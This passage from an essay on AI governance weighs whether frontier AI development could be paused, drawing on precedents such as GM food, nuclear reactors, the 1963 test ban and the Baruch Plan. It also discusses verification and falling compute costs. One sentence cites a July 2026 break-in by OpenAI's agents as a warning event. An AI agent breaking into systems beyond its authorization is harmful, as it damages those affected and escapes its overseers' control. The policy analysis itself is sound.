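Refusing advanced AI is harder than refusing GM food was, because a business that wants the best model has no equivalent to buy instead. Barnett expects society's dependence on AI to be difficult to reverse, and notes that investors are building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. The pause Barnett proposes would let people keep using existing models, so users would lose little at first, but investors would lose a great deal. AI's position looks more like that of France's reactor programme than that of Denmark's, which opponents stopped early.

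Only a few companies build frontier models, nearly all of them American or Chinese, which makes them easier to regulate. Barnett thinks the two governments could make an agreement and bring in their allies, though this would be harder if more countries built frontier AI or stopped siding with either power.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a mathematical game to analyse such a deal. One plan it discusses, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. In the game, a country that holds back alone is exposed to its rival's progress, but both gain if both hold back. The agreement lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. The gains depend on assumptions about payoffs, including that a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe, so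 a government that thinks this risk is small would have less reason to sign.

The precedents on this point are not encouraging. The 1963 test ban is the closest parallel in the table, and it left governments free to test underground. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews scholarship on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. One lesson is that rivals will not consider an agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could raise that objection to a pause while American companies are ahead.

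AI's nearest equivalent to a warning event, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, killed nobody and led few people to protest. It mainly influenced people inside the industry, much as Chernobyl influenced Germans who were already protesting.

The campaigners have gained allies since 2023, when Harrison found no governing party that supported a pause. Governors now support pauses on data centres, members of both parties in Congress have proposed safety bills, and more than 1,300 AI workers have signed a letter on pacing, but no major government has proposed to halt frontier training. Maas wrote in 2022 that public aversion, which had helped past efforts at restraint, was weak or absent for AI. That has changed in the United States, where most voters in the CBS exit poll said AI does more harm than good.

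Gains against AI may be harder to keep than those in most earlier cases. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, three years after a model just exceeded a legal compute limit, a developer could match it with 1/27 of the compute and stay well below the limit.

Collective action that succeeds late would also achieve less against advanced AI than against earlier technologies. Germany could close its reactors decades after opening them, but a developer cannot prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy of a trained model, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem. A reader similarly told Harrison that people used nuclear weapons, CFCs and GM crops before they turned against them, and that with artificial general intelligence this might be too late. Harrison agreed that geoengineering,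 which opponents resisted before anyone used it, is the closer match in this respect.

### Whether a general-purpose technology has a precedent

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, spreads through the whole economy and leads to many further inventions. Suleyman's pessimism about containment rests largely on the history of such technologies. If AI is one, a ban on one crop or one kind of reactor is a poor guide to whether AI can be contained.

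One of Harrison's two replies is that even Suleyman's examples include long delays. By Suleyman's account, the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Most campaigners against frontier AI would welcome a delay a tenth as long, although the empire may have lost learning and trade because of its delay.

The other reply is that the best precedents for restraining AI are technologies driven by similar forces, even if they were less general. Harrison argues that individual inventors developed electricity, the telephone and the car, whereas a few very rich companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. On this view, nuclear weapons and GM crops are better precedents than those inventions.

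That contrast oversimplifies the history. Large companies such as General Electric brought electricity to most homes, and the internet began as a Pentagon project. Harrison is more convincing in saying that it matters who drives a technology, because a few large developers are easier to find and regulate than thousands of workshops. But those developers also have more money and closer ties to government.

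Generality still matters, mainly because it makes a technology harder to give up. A technology with many uses has many users who would resist losing it, and a national government is more likely to see it as a source of power. Generality also makes violations of a ban harder to spot. AI Impacts points out that everyone can tell when a company is building a nuclear power plant, but a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. An outsider could confirm a halt to frontier training only with access to the computers or to reliable records of how they were used.
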